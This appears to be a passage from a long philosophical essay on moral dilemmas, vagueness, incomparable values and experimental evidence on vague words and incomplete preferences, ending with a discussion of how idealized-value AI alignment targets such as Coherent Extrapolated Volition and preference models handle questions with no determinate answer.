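This fits a distinction in Vallentyne's *Two types of moral dilemmas* (1989). In an obligation dilemma more than one act is required, and in a prohibition dilemma no available act is permissible. Vallentyne argues that prohibition dilemmas are much harder to rule out. Sophie's case suggests one reason. She can name one child, name the other or refuse to choose. Suppose all three are forbidden. By inheritance, forbidding one requires her to take one of the other two, but no single option is both required and forbidden. We get a contradiction only if we combine the prohibitions by agglomeration. So someone who has already given up agglomeration can accept that Sophie has no permissible option without giving up any principle in the second proof, provided we describe her duties as prohibitions. The same reasoning does not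 work for the student, because each of his two duties requires him to do something.

### Duties that cannot be ranked

Another argument for dilemmas starts from the variety of values. According to Rajczi's (2002) summary in *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Thomas Nagel holds that utility, justice, ideals of human excellence and other sources of moral value cannot be reduced to one another and cannot always be compared. Some conflicts between them therefore have no resolution, and the result is a dilemma. Nagel suggests this might happen if torturing a terrorist were the only way to stop a bomb from destroying a city.

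The conclusion follows only if we add a rule about how reasons produce duties. If an act is required only when the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons for the alternatives, then neither act is required when the reasons cannot be ranked, and both may be permissible. If instead a moral requirement binds us unless a stronger one overrides it, then both requirements bind in such a case, and there is a dilemma.

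Incomparability is no reason to prefer the rule that leads to a dilemma. That rule would also turn every exact tie into a dilemma, including a clash between two equally trivial promises. Even if Raz and Chang are right that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, it follows only that neither duty outweighs the other. That is enough for a dilemma by Sinnott-Armstrong's definition, but it does not show that the student deserves blame whether he stays or goes.

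Rajczi thinks philosophers have been looking for dilemmas in the wrong place, and that whether every option can be wrong depends on whether some acts are absolutely forbidden. If torture is wrong whatever the benefits, there is no need to weigh the reasons for and against it. But most people who believe in absolute prohibitions apply them only to what someone freely does, such as murder or torture, and not to what someone allows to happen. These prohibitions can never leave a person without a permissible option, because it is always possible to do nothing. The official who refuses to torture the terrorist lets the bomb explode but breaks no absolute prohibition.

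A dilemma could arise if morality also absolutely forbade allowing certain things to happen. Opponents object that a ban on allowing a million deaths would depend on the number of deaths, whereas absolute prohibitions do not depend on how much is at stake. If they did, murder would be permissible whenever it prevented a greater number of murders. Rajczi answers that the ban could cover allowing even one person to die, and concludes that we have no good reason yet to rule this out.

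An absolute ban on letting people die would be so demanding that nearly everyone would be breaking it nearly all the time, since at almost any moment there is someone they could save and are not saving. A ban on letting one's own children die is more believable and would apply to Sophie. But Rajczi points out that if a parent could feed starving children only by murdering someone for food, we would ordinarily think the murder was still forbidden. Rajczi concludes that letting the children starve is not absolutely forbidden. A defender of dilemmas could reply that both are forbidden, but that assumes what the example was supposed to help us decide.

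Lisa Tessman gives a related argument for dilemmas. Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, because violating them imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If two of these requirements conflict, the agent will fail to meet at least one. Alan Donagan, who also thought that moral rules hold absolutely, argued that each rule has unstated conditions that account for apparent exceptions. On Donagan's view, a rule against naming a child to be killed might have a condition that exempts Sophie.

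### Guilt after the best choice

Defenders of dilemmas also appeal to what people feel afterwards. If the student joins the Free French, he will probably feel guilty about leaving his mother, and we would think less of him if he didn't. If he stays, he will feel guilty about not fighting, and that will seem just as appropriate. Defenders argue that guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, and conclude that he does wrong either way. Philosophers call guilt that remains after such a choice "moral residue".

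Bernard Williams explained the residue by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts of desire. When two beliefs conflict and we discover which is true, we drop the other. But someone who wants both sunshine for the beach and a thunderstorm to watch from the porch still wants the storm after deciding that the beach matters more. Williams thought that an "ought" we do not act on survives in the same way. In Greek legend, Agamemnon kills his daughter Iphigenia so that a goddess will let his fleet sail to Troy. Williams thought that only a glib moralist would call Agamemnon irrational for lying awake afterwards, even if he chose the better course. If his duty to his daughter had been merely prima facie, and his duty as commander had defeated it, he should have felt relief at avoiding a mistake.

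Michael Walzer tries to show that this distress depends on what people believe about their acts. Members of a firing squad do not know whose rifle holds a blank, which makes it easier for them to live with killing someone they think deserves to die. He argues that the blank would not help if they knew the prisoner was innocent, even if they believed there was an overriding reason to execute him.

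The painful feeling that the argument from residue relies on could be something other than guilt. McConnell points out that people can regret a loss without believing they did wrong. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain intensely and still be right to think she did nothing wrong. Regret can be as strong as guilt, but only guilt involves the belief that one has done wrong. Insisting that the student should feel guilt therefore assumes that he did wrong, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

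Lane defends the argument against this reply, although he thinks dilemmas are impossible. Agamemnon is distressed at himself for killing his daughter, as well as sorry that she is dead. McConnell's account leaves out this distress because it treats regret as a response to a bad state of affairs. Lane also rejects the suggestion, which he finds in Kai Nielsen, that Agamemnon feels guilty without being guilty, as many people do. Onlookers who know all the facts also think his distress is appropriate.

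But distress at oneself can be appropriate without wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Bill, who is driving carefully when seven-year-old Johnny sleds under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen him coming. He feels something very like guilt, and we would be uneasy if he calmly said that he had nothing to apologise for. Lane thinks agents in supposed dilemmas have this feeling, which Bernard Williams himself named agent-regret. For Lane, it reflects a requirement to take responsibility for what one has caused, even when one is not to blame. Bill may not feel exactly what Agamemnon feels, since Agamemnon chose to kill Iphigenia, but his case still shows that we cannot infer wrongdoing from distress at oneself that seems fitting.

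Other kinds of residue are no better as evidence that every option was wrong. Someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise so they can help a person in need should still make it up to the person they promised. Simon Blackburn adds that a coach who correctly picks Agnes for the team may still owe Belinda some encouragement.

The argument also applies to cases that aren't dilemmas. If Agamemnon made the better choice, one of his duties outweighed the other and he had a right option. His distress would then show that an act can be right overall and still break a duty, but not that every option he had was wrong overall. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step even to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

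### Whether morality can demand the impossible

Sayre-McCord's own argument against dilemmas is moral where the others were logical. It grows out of the feeling that calling Sophie a wrongdoer miscasts a victim. We would have a complaint against a god who arranged the world so that people could not obey his commandments and then condemned them for disobeying. If morality contained dilemmas, we would have the same complaint against morality:

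1. Every theory that allows dilemmas demands the impossible.
2. Each of these theories has a "fairer counterpart". Where the original theory says O(A) and O(B) and the agent cannot do both, the counterpart says O(A or B). Otherwise it reaches the same conclusions for the same reasons.
3. Other things being equal, the original theory is worse, because it makes unfair demands.
4. Nothing else counts in favour of the original over its counterpart.
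5. Any plausible moral theory recognises that demanding the impossible is unfair.
6. So every plausible theory that allows dilemmas is worse, by its own standards, than a theory that does not.

If we should believe in dilemmas only when the best moral theory allows them, it follows that we should not believe in them.

One objection is that this confuses improving our theory of morality with describing a better morality. Suppose we work out what the law of the land is and then design fairer laws. Designing them gives us no reason to revise our account of what the law is. Sayre-McCord agrees about law but thinks morality is different. If we discovered principles that were morally better than the ones we had taken to be the principles of morality, we would have a reason to think we had been mistaken.

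That seems right for some kinds of unfairness and wrong for others. An only child may have a much heavier duty to an ailing parent than someone with five siblings. Equal burdens would be fairer, but the only child still has the duty. Sayre-McCord could answer that the unfairness there comes from the circumstances, since the only child can at least fulfil the duty. A robust realist, who holds that moral facts do not depend on us, may still ask why a demand that nobody can meet could not be one of those facts.

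The argument has other limits, some of which Sayre-McCord concedes. It has no force against a theory whose basic principles directly entail conflicting duties, because adding the exception would destroy the theory's central idea. It is also weaker if "wrong" does not imply blame. One objection to the fourth step is that the counterpart would let Sophie decide by tossing a coin. Sayre-McCord answers that tossing a coin can be an unacceptable way to choose even when both choices are permissible, perhaps because it would show too little appreciation of what is at stake.

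### When there is no fact about which duty prevails

The student's conflict might also be indeterminate. Suppose "outweighs" is vague as applied to his two duties, so that on some sharpenings his duty to his mother outweighs his duty to fight, and on the others the reverse is true. Quite different claims are true in this case than in a dilemma, although the two are easy to confuse.

| Claim | His duty to his mother is stronger | He may choose freely | He is in a dilemma | It is indeterminate which duty prevails |
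|---|---|---|---|---|
| He ought to stay | true | false | true | indeterminate |
| He ought to go | false | false | true | indeterminate |
| Either he ought to stay or he ought to go | true | false | true | definitely true |
| His only duty is to do one or the other | false | true | false | definitely false |
| He does wrong whichever he chooses | false | false | true | definitely false |

If it is indeterminate which duty prevails, then on every sharpening exactly one course is wrong, so it is definitely false that both are. "Ought implies can", agglomeration, inheritance and the ban on requiring what is forbidden can all hold on every sharpening. The two proofs don't apply, because no sharpening makes the first two lines of either proof true together. So anyone convinced that the student's question has no answer can say so without giving up any principle about "ought".

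This explanation does not work for Sophie, at least if her children's claims on her are exactly alike. A sharpening that made her duty to one child stronger would treat two identical claims differently, which the meaning of "outweighs" does not allow. Her duties therefore tie on every admissible sharpening. Either she may choose which child to save, or she does wrong whichever one she saves.

The views also differ about guilt. If the student is in a dilemma and stays, he should feel guilty about not fighting. If it is indeterminate which duty prevails, it is also indeterminate whether he did wrong, and so whether guilt is fitting. In either case he can appropriately regret what he gave up, which is one reason he cannot tell which case he is in by examining his feelings.

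Ideal reflection would lead the student to a different conclusion on each reading. If one duty is stronger, enough reflection should reveal which, unless the fact is hidden from even an ideal reasoner. If the choice is free, he would learn that he may do either. If he faces a dilemma, he could know everything about his duties and still have no permissible option. He might still learn that one wrong was less serious, or what he would owe his mother after leaving. If it is indeterminate which duty prevails, he could know that one particular course is required, though there is no fact about which.

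Reflection might also show that part of the dispute over dilemmas is about the word "ought". If "ought" gives a final verdict on what to do, agglomeration and "ought implies can" are hard to deny, and together they rule out dilemmas. If it refers to the claims other people have on us, those claims can conflict, and a person can fail to meet one while doing the best thing available. Someone who reflects carefully could use a different word for each meaning and agree with both sides about most of Sophie's situation. They would still have to decide whether a mother deserves any blame for failing to meet one child's claim when a guard has made it impossible to meet both, and the logic of "ought" does not settle that.

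## What disagreement and experiments on people can show

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about cases like Sophie's, and disagreement among other people about abortion is just as stubborn. Some moral realists think part of this disagreement lasts because the questions have no answer. Psychologists and economists have also asked people about borderline cases and observed what they do when they seem unable to rank two options. All of this evidence comes from people who have not completed an ideal reflection, so we may learn little from it about which questions would remain open after one.

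### From disagreement to indeterminacy

In the early eighteenth century the philosopher Samuel Clarke held that right and wrong differ as plainly as white and black. In a passage Dougherty quotes, he explained how sensible people could still confuse them: two colours can shade into each other so gradually that even a skilled eye cannot find where one ends. Clarke used borderline cases to explain ignorance, but modern realists such as Brink, Shafer-Landau and Ernest Sosa use them to explain disagreement. They think some disputes depend on ordinary facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, and others on self-interest or ideology. But they add that some of the remaining questions are vague, and that we should not expect people to agree about those.

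Vasile (2010), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy*, follows Shafer-Landau in thinking that a disagreement between two fully informed and rational people would be a harder case for a moral realist than actual disagreements, because actual people make mistakes. If one of the two says that an act is wrong and the other says that it isn't, we would normally conclude that one of them is mistaken. Indeterminacy seems to offer a way to avoid that conclusion, since the relevant considerations might not determine a single answer.

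But ideal judges could agree that the question was vague, as Shafer-Landau pointed out. Some realists accept this and distinguish disagreeing from failing to agree. If two judges think it is vague whether Darryl may look away for 33 seconds, they have not agreed that he may, but neither has contradicted the other.

This reply does not fit most real disputes. When people argue about abortion, usually one says that it is permissible and the other that it is wrong, and they do not both say that the matter is vague. If there is no fact about which of them is right, both have claimed too much, and the realist is again attributing disagreement to people's mistakes. Vasile notes a related tension in realism. Realists often argue that moral disputes persist because both sides assume there is a right answer, and they count this as evidence for realism. But if some disputes persist because there is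 no right answer, that assumption is false in those cases.

Vasile's larger worry is that realists cannot accept that indeterminacy is very common, and would also weaken their position if they blamed most of the remaining disagreement on error. So realists need to show that people agree about a great deal, and that people agree because they have some reliable way of finding moral truths, not just because they had similar upbringings.

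Explaining agreement and explaining disagreement may call for different theories. Naturalists who think moral facts cause our moral beliefs can more easily explain agreement, while constructivists, who think moral truths are whatever ideal judges would conclude, can more easily explain disagreement between such judges. If constructivism is right, the judges could not notice in advance that a question was indeterminate, because nothing would make it so until they had reached their verdicts. Vasile nevertheless concludes that realism can explain both agreement and disagreement.

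On the constructivist view, a lasting disagreement between ideal judges would make a question indeterminate. For a realist, it would only be evidence of indeterminacy, and not very strong, because two people could also disagree forever about a hidden cut-off. On both views, the relevant disagreement is between ideal judges, and nobody has observed it.

### Dworkin on uncertainty

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people conclude far too easily that a question has no answer. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996) and *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he distinguished uncertainty from indeterminacy. Suppose a woman has studied the arguments about abortion and finds neither side more convincing. That is enough for her to say that she is uncertain. But if she says there is no right answer, she is making a further moral claim, which needs an argument just as much as the claim that abortion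 is wrong.

The claim that there is a right answer seems to need an argument too. Someone who is uncertain whether Darryl may look away for 33 seconds can also be uncertain whether the question has an answer. So Dworkin's point shows that we can't infer indeterminacy from our own hesitation, but it gives us no reason to believe that every moral question has an answer.

Vagueness comes closest to meeting Dworkin's demand. On the semantic view, there might be no fact about 33 seconds because nothing about how we use "permissible" seems to favour one cut-off over its neighbours. That is an argument, not just an admission that we don't know the answer, although epistemicists reject it. But Dworkin denied that vague words must lead to indeterminate verdicts. If a criminal statute contains a vague word, a legal principle may require judges to apply the statute only in clear cases, so even a borderline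 case has a definite outcome. The moral code in which borderline promises lapse works the same way.

The small-improvement argument is more vulnerable to his objection because it relies on inferring that neither of two careers is better from the fact that neither seems better. Chang tries to supply the missing evidence with her example of the committee comparing Aye and Bea.

We also need a positive argument to show that a situation is a moral dilemma, because failing to find a better option does not show that both options are wrong. Defenders of dilemmas recognise this when they appeal to the guilt that Sophie would feel.

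### How people use vague words

In 1999 the psychologist Nicolao Bonini and colleagues, including the epistemicist Timothy Williamson, published a test of how speakers treat vague words. They asked some Italian students for the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is "tall", and others for the greatest height that makes it false. In one study the average answers were about 180 and 164 centimetres for "tall", and about 77 and 62 years for "old".

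Bonini's team preferred an epistemic explanation of these gaps, although the gaps look like regions where a claim is neither true nor false. They suggested that people treat "tall" as having an exact boundary they don't know, and avoid judging heights anywhere near it because applying a word wrongly seems worse than failing to apply it. They found similar gaps when they asked about the average height of 30-year-old Italians, an exact figure that few people know.

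The gaps may have come from the wording. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, point out that the instructions asked for the smallest height, but the answer line asked people to complete a sentence saying that a man is tall if he is at least so many centimetres. Any large enough number makes that sentence true. They gave 713 students at two Canadian universities questions with either the old wording or a clearer one. With the old wording, the gaps for "tall", "old" and "long" reappeared. With the clearer wording, there was no significant gap for "old" or "long", and the answers for "tall" overlapped, since students on average put the smallest height for "tall" at 167 centimetres and the greatest height for "not tall" at 174.

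Some students left the clearer questions blank or wrote that they were absurd. A consistent epistemicist should also leave them blank, since epistemicism holds that nobody can know the number. Serchuk and colleagues conclude that experiments like this cannot reliably support any theory of vagueness, because nearly every theory can explain a gap, an overlap or neither. That seems right, and it means their own overlap is no better as evidence for a theory than the Italian gaps are.

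In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 Canadian students a picture of five men in a police line-up. The men ranged from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall, and the man in the middle was 5 feet 11 inches. Alxatib and Pelletier asked the students whether four sentences about each man were true, rather than asking them for a boundary.

| Sentence about the middle man | True | False | Can't tell |
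|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Few students chose "can't tell", which is some evidence against the idea that they thought there was a boundary they didn't know. The answers do not fit supervaluation neatly either. More students accepted "He is tall and not tall" than rejected it, although it is false on every way of making "tall" precise. About a third of those who accepted it also said that "He is tall" and "He is not tall" were both false.

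Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by suggesting that "tall" can mean either tall on every sharpening or tall on at least one. People normally choose the first, stronger reading, so they deny both that a borderline man is tall and that he is not tall. Nobody could be "tall and not tall" on that reading, so people switch to the weaker one for that description, which then means that he is a borderline case.

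In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) found something similar with 149 American students. The students saw seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle a little closer to the square in each pair, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a sentence such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". About half of the students gave their highest ratings somewhere in the middle of the series, and most gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7. Only 14 gave every pair the lowest rating, as someone who thinks contradictions are always false should.

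The pattern was the same for "The circle both is and isn't near the square". Because "near" occurs only once there, it is harder to argue that the word changed its meaning halfway through the sentence and that the students weren't really accepting a contradiction. Ripley takes this as evidence against theories on which "near" changes its content as "you" does when a speaker turns to someone else.

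Researchers could easily ask people whether a 33-second diversion "is and isn't permissible", and many might agree. If the semantic view is correct, their answers would be some evidence that how people use "permissible" leaves the question open. An epistemicist would reply that speakers can be wrong about where their own words apply. A realist like Schoenfield would think the answers no more relevant than Cheryl's survey. Someone who reflected for long enough might also stop using the word as the students do.

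Professional philosophers, who have thought about vagueness for much longer than these students had, are divided too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about half of those who answered the question on vagueness favoured a semantic account, and most of the others chose an epistemic or a metaphysical one. The question was about vagueness in general, so someone could choose the semantic account because of words like "bald" and still think morality itself is vague. If lasting disagreement among experts showed indeterminacy, there would be no fact about what vagueness is, which few on any side would accept.

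### Choices people would rather not make

Incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked, are hard to detect because most experiments require people to choose. Researchers have therefore let people randomize, defer the choice or say they don't know.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered people 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls. The first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, and participants knew the mixture each time. The second always held the same unknown mixture. Participants won €15 if they drew a ball of their chosen colour. They could pick either urn or let a fair random device pick for them. On the standard theories, a person should find the urns equally good at one mixture at most, so nobody should use the device more than once. But 48 per cent of the 35 people in the main analysis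 used it at least twice. In a second experiment, which replaced the unknown urn with a certain €7.50, 90 per cent used the device once or never.

People might also use the device because they like to randomize. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) tested this in the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, on people whose choices had departed from the standard theories. About half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing, and the behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations.

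In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to make 50 comparisons between gambles and let them answer "I don't know". The prizes depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants knew that the researchers would use their answers to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, pay them accordingly, and ignore any comparison they could not make. Of the participants, 39 per cent said "I don't know" at least once, but they gave that answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. In another part of the experiment, the same people had to choose every time, and 95 per cent reversed at least one preference they had stated when they could say "I don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti think these reversals reveal incomplete preferences that people do not notice, though they allow that some may be errors.

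In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa‐Gomes, Cueva and colleagues made one group choose between real goods and let another group pay a small cost to defer the choice. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than the first group's, as we would expect if people choose erratically when they have to choose between options they cannot rank.

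But people also defer decisions for other reasons. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* describes seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on how much the options conflicted, though it disappeared when one option was clearly best. If Sartre's student puts off his decision, it may be because so much depends on it, not because he can't rank his options.

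Even when people really cannot rank two options, there may be a fact about which is better. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) asked people to bet on which of two shapes was larger. People could also divide their chances between the two bets, and for each bet they could name a range of probabilities at which they would let chance decide between it and a lottery. Many people's choices fitted the standard theory, but those that didn't often conflicted even with very general theories that assume people can rank every pair of options. Yet one of the shapes was larger, and anyone who measured them would have known which bet to take. Cettolin and Riedl's sealed urn also held a definite number of red balls, so in both experiments full information would remove this kind of incompleteness.

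More information might not remove the kind of indecision that Nielsen and Rigotti found. Of the people who were certain how likely a verb was, 36 per cent still said at least once that they could not rank two gambles, compared with 43 per cent of those who were uncertain. When the researchers told a separate group the exact probability, about as many people had trouble ranking the gambles. They seem to have lacked a settled attitude to risk, which information about the gambles could not give them, though reflection might.

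Dohmen and Gerasimou's *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (2024) reports the nearest thing to a test of reflection. They gave 308 people the same 15 choices between lotteries five times, with no feedback. By the last round, 57.5 per cent made choices that fitted a consistent ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. In every round, people could avoid a choice at a small expected cost. They did so rarely, mostly when the choice was difficult, and about as often at the end as at the beginning. So repetition alone made people more consistent without making them less hesitant. But five rounds of choosing between lotteries are a very small part of what ideal reflection would involve, and none of the choices was a moral one, such as whether to stay with one's mother or serve one's country.

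### Whether people accept impossible duties

Researchers have also tested "ought implies can", the principle behind one of the proofs that dilemmas are impossible. In eight experiments published in 2015, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri found that people often say someone has a moral obligation to do something they know the person cannot do. But participants were much less willing to blame someone who was unable to act.

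Vladimir Chituc and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, reported a different pattern in 2016. They described a man who has promised to meet a friend and can no longer arrive in time. Most participants said he still ought to keep the promise if he had deliberately left too late, but not if the delay wasn't his fault. Their judgements about what he ought to do followed their judgements about blame rather than about what he could do.

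These results give defenders of dilemmas only limited support. In the second study, people accepted an impossible duty mainly when the man had caused the problem himself, but Sophie did nothing to cause hers. The first study suggests that people recognise duties nobody could fulfil, but also that they separate having such a duty from deserving blame. That fits Sinnott-Armstrong's weaker definition of a dilemma better than Sayre-McCord's, which involves blame.

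The first result may also depend on how the researchers asked the question. In 2017 Miklos Kurthy and colleagues argued that Buckwalter and Turri's design was flawed. Using an improved design, they found that people did make obligation depend on ability. In all of these studies people gave quick verdicts on short stories. Someone who says that a man ought to keep a promise he cannot keep might take it back after seeing that the same reasoning would allow Sartre's student to have a duty to be in two countries at once.

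## What stays undefined in a target built from idealized values

The experiments tested people as they are now, but some proposals for AI rely on what people would value after ideal reflection. When a goal based on those values gives no verdict, how much it leaves undefined and what remains to work with depend on whether the cause is vagueness, unranked values or a moral dilemma.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

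The best-known of these proposals is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. If we know this and hand him box A, we do what he asked but don't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better.

A very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In the version described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, it would act on these wishes to the extent that most people would predictably share them. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else.

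Yudkowsky expected many extrapolated wishes to be unclear. A volition has "spread" if it is unpredictable, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. It is "muddled" if it is inconsistent, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't.

People's wishes can also conflict, and Yudkowsky did not want to settle conflicts by counting votes. A weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent. He also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging everyone to fill their lives with them.

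Where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should leave the problem pending instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Another page called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's later explanation that "coherent" means the AI should act on the parts of extrapolated wishes that are coherent, not that the wishes are bound to be coherent.

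Yudkowsky called his measures ad hoc. Within two days he also decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the initial design, which was meant to ask people what system they wanted next. He accepted that different initial designs might lead to different stable results.

These rules deal with unpredictable and inconsistent wishes, and they may not cover someone who consistently and predictably reaches no ranking. Suppose the AI models the reflections of Sartre's student a thousand times, with small differences in what he reads and whom he meets. If he decides to stay in 500 runs and to go in the other 500, his volition has spread. If he always ends up wishing he had made the other choice, his volition is muddled. But if he concludes every time that neither course is better and that they are not equally good, his wishes are coherent, with neither spread nor muddle, but they don't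 include a choice.

Later writers have doubted that extrapolation would produce much agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that coherence gets harder the further we extrapolate, because people differ more in their distant ideals than in their everyday wishes. It suggests first finding what humanity coherently wants, then extrapolating from that.

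### Which idealization counts

The proposal also needs an account of what makes reflection ideal. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The word "because" separates this view from robust realism. A robust realist could agree that ideal reasoners would value the right things, but would think they had discovered what was valuable, whereas an idealizing subjectivist thinks the reasoners' attitudes make those things valuable.

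People have no fixed goal that we could hold constant while giving them more knowledge, as we could with a robot programmed to maximize paperclips. Their values are an inconsistent mix of desires, habits and principles, which the idealization procedure is supposed to make coherent. We can't choose the procedure by asking which one gets a person's values right, because on this view there is nothing to get right until the procedure has finished.

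Giving people full information would not be enough to determine their idealized values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would say afterwards that it had helped them see more clearly. Even if ideal reflection included reading every book, the order might affect which values someone ended up with. Full information also would not determine how much weight to give moral intuitions relative to simple principles.

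Letting people choose their own idealization procedures might not settle which to use, because they may be as divided about procedures as they are about everything else. Asking which procedure they would choose once idealized might not settle it either, because people we had brainwashed might also approve of what we had done to them.

Carlsmith therefore worries that there is no fact about which idealized self has authority. Vagueness, unranked values or a dilemma might leave a different gap, since they could prevent a verdict even if everyone agreed on the procedure. But the two gaps are easy to confuse. Suppose that under one procedure the student reads about the occupation first and always ends up firmly convinced that he should go. Under another, he starts with his mother's letters and always ends up firmly convinced that he should stay. If neither procedure has more authority, there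 is no fact about which course he would favour after ideal reflection. A slightly safer crossing would change neither conviction, so his options would seem unranked by the small-improvement test, even though each idealized self ranks them firmly.

We can try to separate the two gaps by fixing one procedure and seeing whether he still reaches no ranking. But the procedure must not settle the answer in advance. A procedure that gave his country 60 per cent of the weight would always produce a ranking, but only because we had settled the open question about weights when we chose it.

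*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes three problems in specifying human values: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and keeping up when the target changes. Carlsmith's objection concerns the first. But even if the student had a fixed procedure, full information and stable values, which would solve all three problems, his question could still be open.

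*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal as "volitional all the way down". The paper would require AI systems to be accurate, honest, competent and lawful even if idealized people wanted something else. These requirements might protect people from a bad extrapolation, but they don't rank the student's options.

### What each source leaves behind

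If the student's question is vague, his reflection leaves a set of complete rankings, one for each way of making "better" precise. A comparison is settled if all the rankings agree on it. But higher-order vagueness would make it unclear which rankings belong in the set. For example, if the set includes a ranking that gives his country 40 per cent of the weight, there may be no good reason to exclude one that gives it 39 per cent.

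If his options are incomparable or on a par, he ends up with a single partial ranking, which definitely ranks some pairs of options and definitely leaves others unranked.

A set of rankings looks similar to a partial ranking, because we can turn the first into the second by keeping only the comparisons on which all the rankings agree. But that discards information. Suppose the student could also join a Resistance group near home, which would help his mother less than staying and his country less than going. Suppose there are just two sharpenings:

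| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sharpening | Staying | Local group | Going |
| The other sharpening | Going | Local group | Staying |

Joining the local group is definitely not the best option, because on each sharpening something else is better. A list of the comparisons that hold on every sharpening would leave this out. No pair of options is ranked the same way on every sharpening, so the list would be empty, and joining the local group would appear to be as good a candidate as the others.

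The usual ways of teaching AI systems what people value preserve even less. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply preference data generally have to pick one alternative and cannot say that the two are incomparable, which can make a fully rational person appear irrational. Models fitted to such data usually place every option on a single utility scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably people choose the option with higher expected utility.

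Suppose we ask a large group of people in the student's position three questions. They split evenly between staying and a risky crossing, and also between staying and a slightly safer crossing, but 99 per cent prefer the safer crossing to the risky one. The first two results imply that all three options have the same utility, which contradicts the third. If we collect equally many answers to each question, the best-fitting model predicts that 68 per cent would choose the safer crossing over staying, and 32 per cent would choose the risky crossing over staying. The model has turned an unranked pair into a preference for the safer crossing, although half of the people chose to stay. The same would happen with answers from ideal reflectors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives that can represent incomplete preferences, such as giving each option several utilities or a range of them.

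Keeping several values separate doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers systems that discard an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Such a system would keep both of the student's courses, but it would also keep two options that were exactly equally good. Given a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, it would keep both, because the cake option is better in one respect. So we can't infer that options are incommensurate from the fact that the system keeps them. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that the system must eventually act, and that this will require a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that some values have no right weighting.

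A dilemma can leave a gap even when a person's values rank every option. Sophie might judge that naming one child is as bad as naming the other, and that refusing to choose is worse. But if she faces a real dilemma, none of these options is permissible. She could follow an instruction to do the least bad thing, but not an instruction to avoid wrongdoing. Yudkowsky's "muddle" includes cases of "damned if you do and damned if you don't", but Sophie's wishes need not be inconsistent, because she could calmly and consistently believe that every option was wrong.

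If epistemicism is true, vagueness leaves nothing in the target undefined, although nobody can find some parts of it. This is hard to combine with idealizing subjectivism, on which the student's own attitudes determine which course is better. If he has reflected for as long as he needs and still favours neither, it is hard to see what could make a hidden answer correct.

An epistemicist could reply that verdicts may contain vague words. Suppose Darryl concludes after ideal reflection that a parent must never look away for dangerously long. If "dangerously" has an exact boundary, his verdict settles whether 33 seconds is permissible, even though he can't tell which way. The phrase "ideal reflection" might also have an exact meaning that nobody knows, so that one procedure counts and very similar ones don't. But the student could then ask why that procedure should have authority over him, just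 as Cheryl could ask why she should care about the exact property that "permissible" happens to pick out. Darryl's case is more convincing because he accepts the rule whose boundary he can't find.

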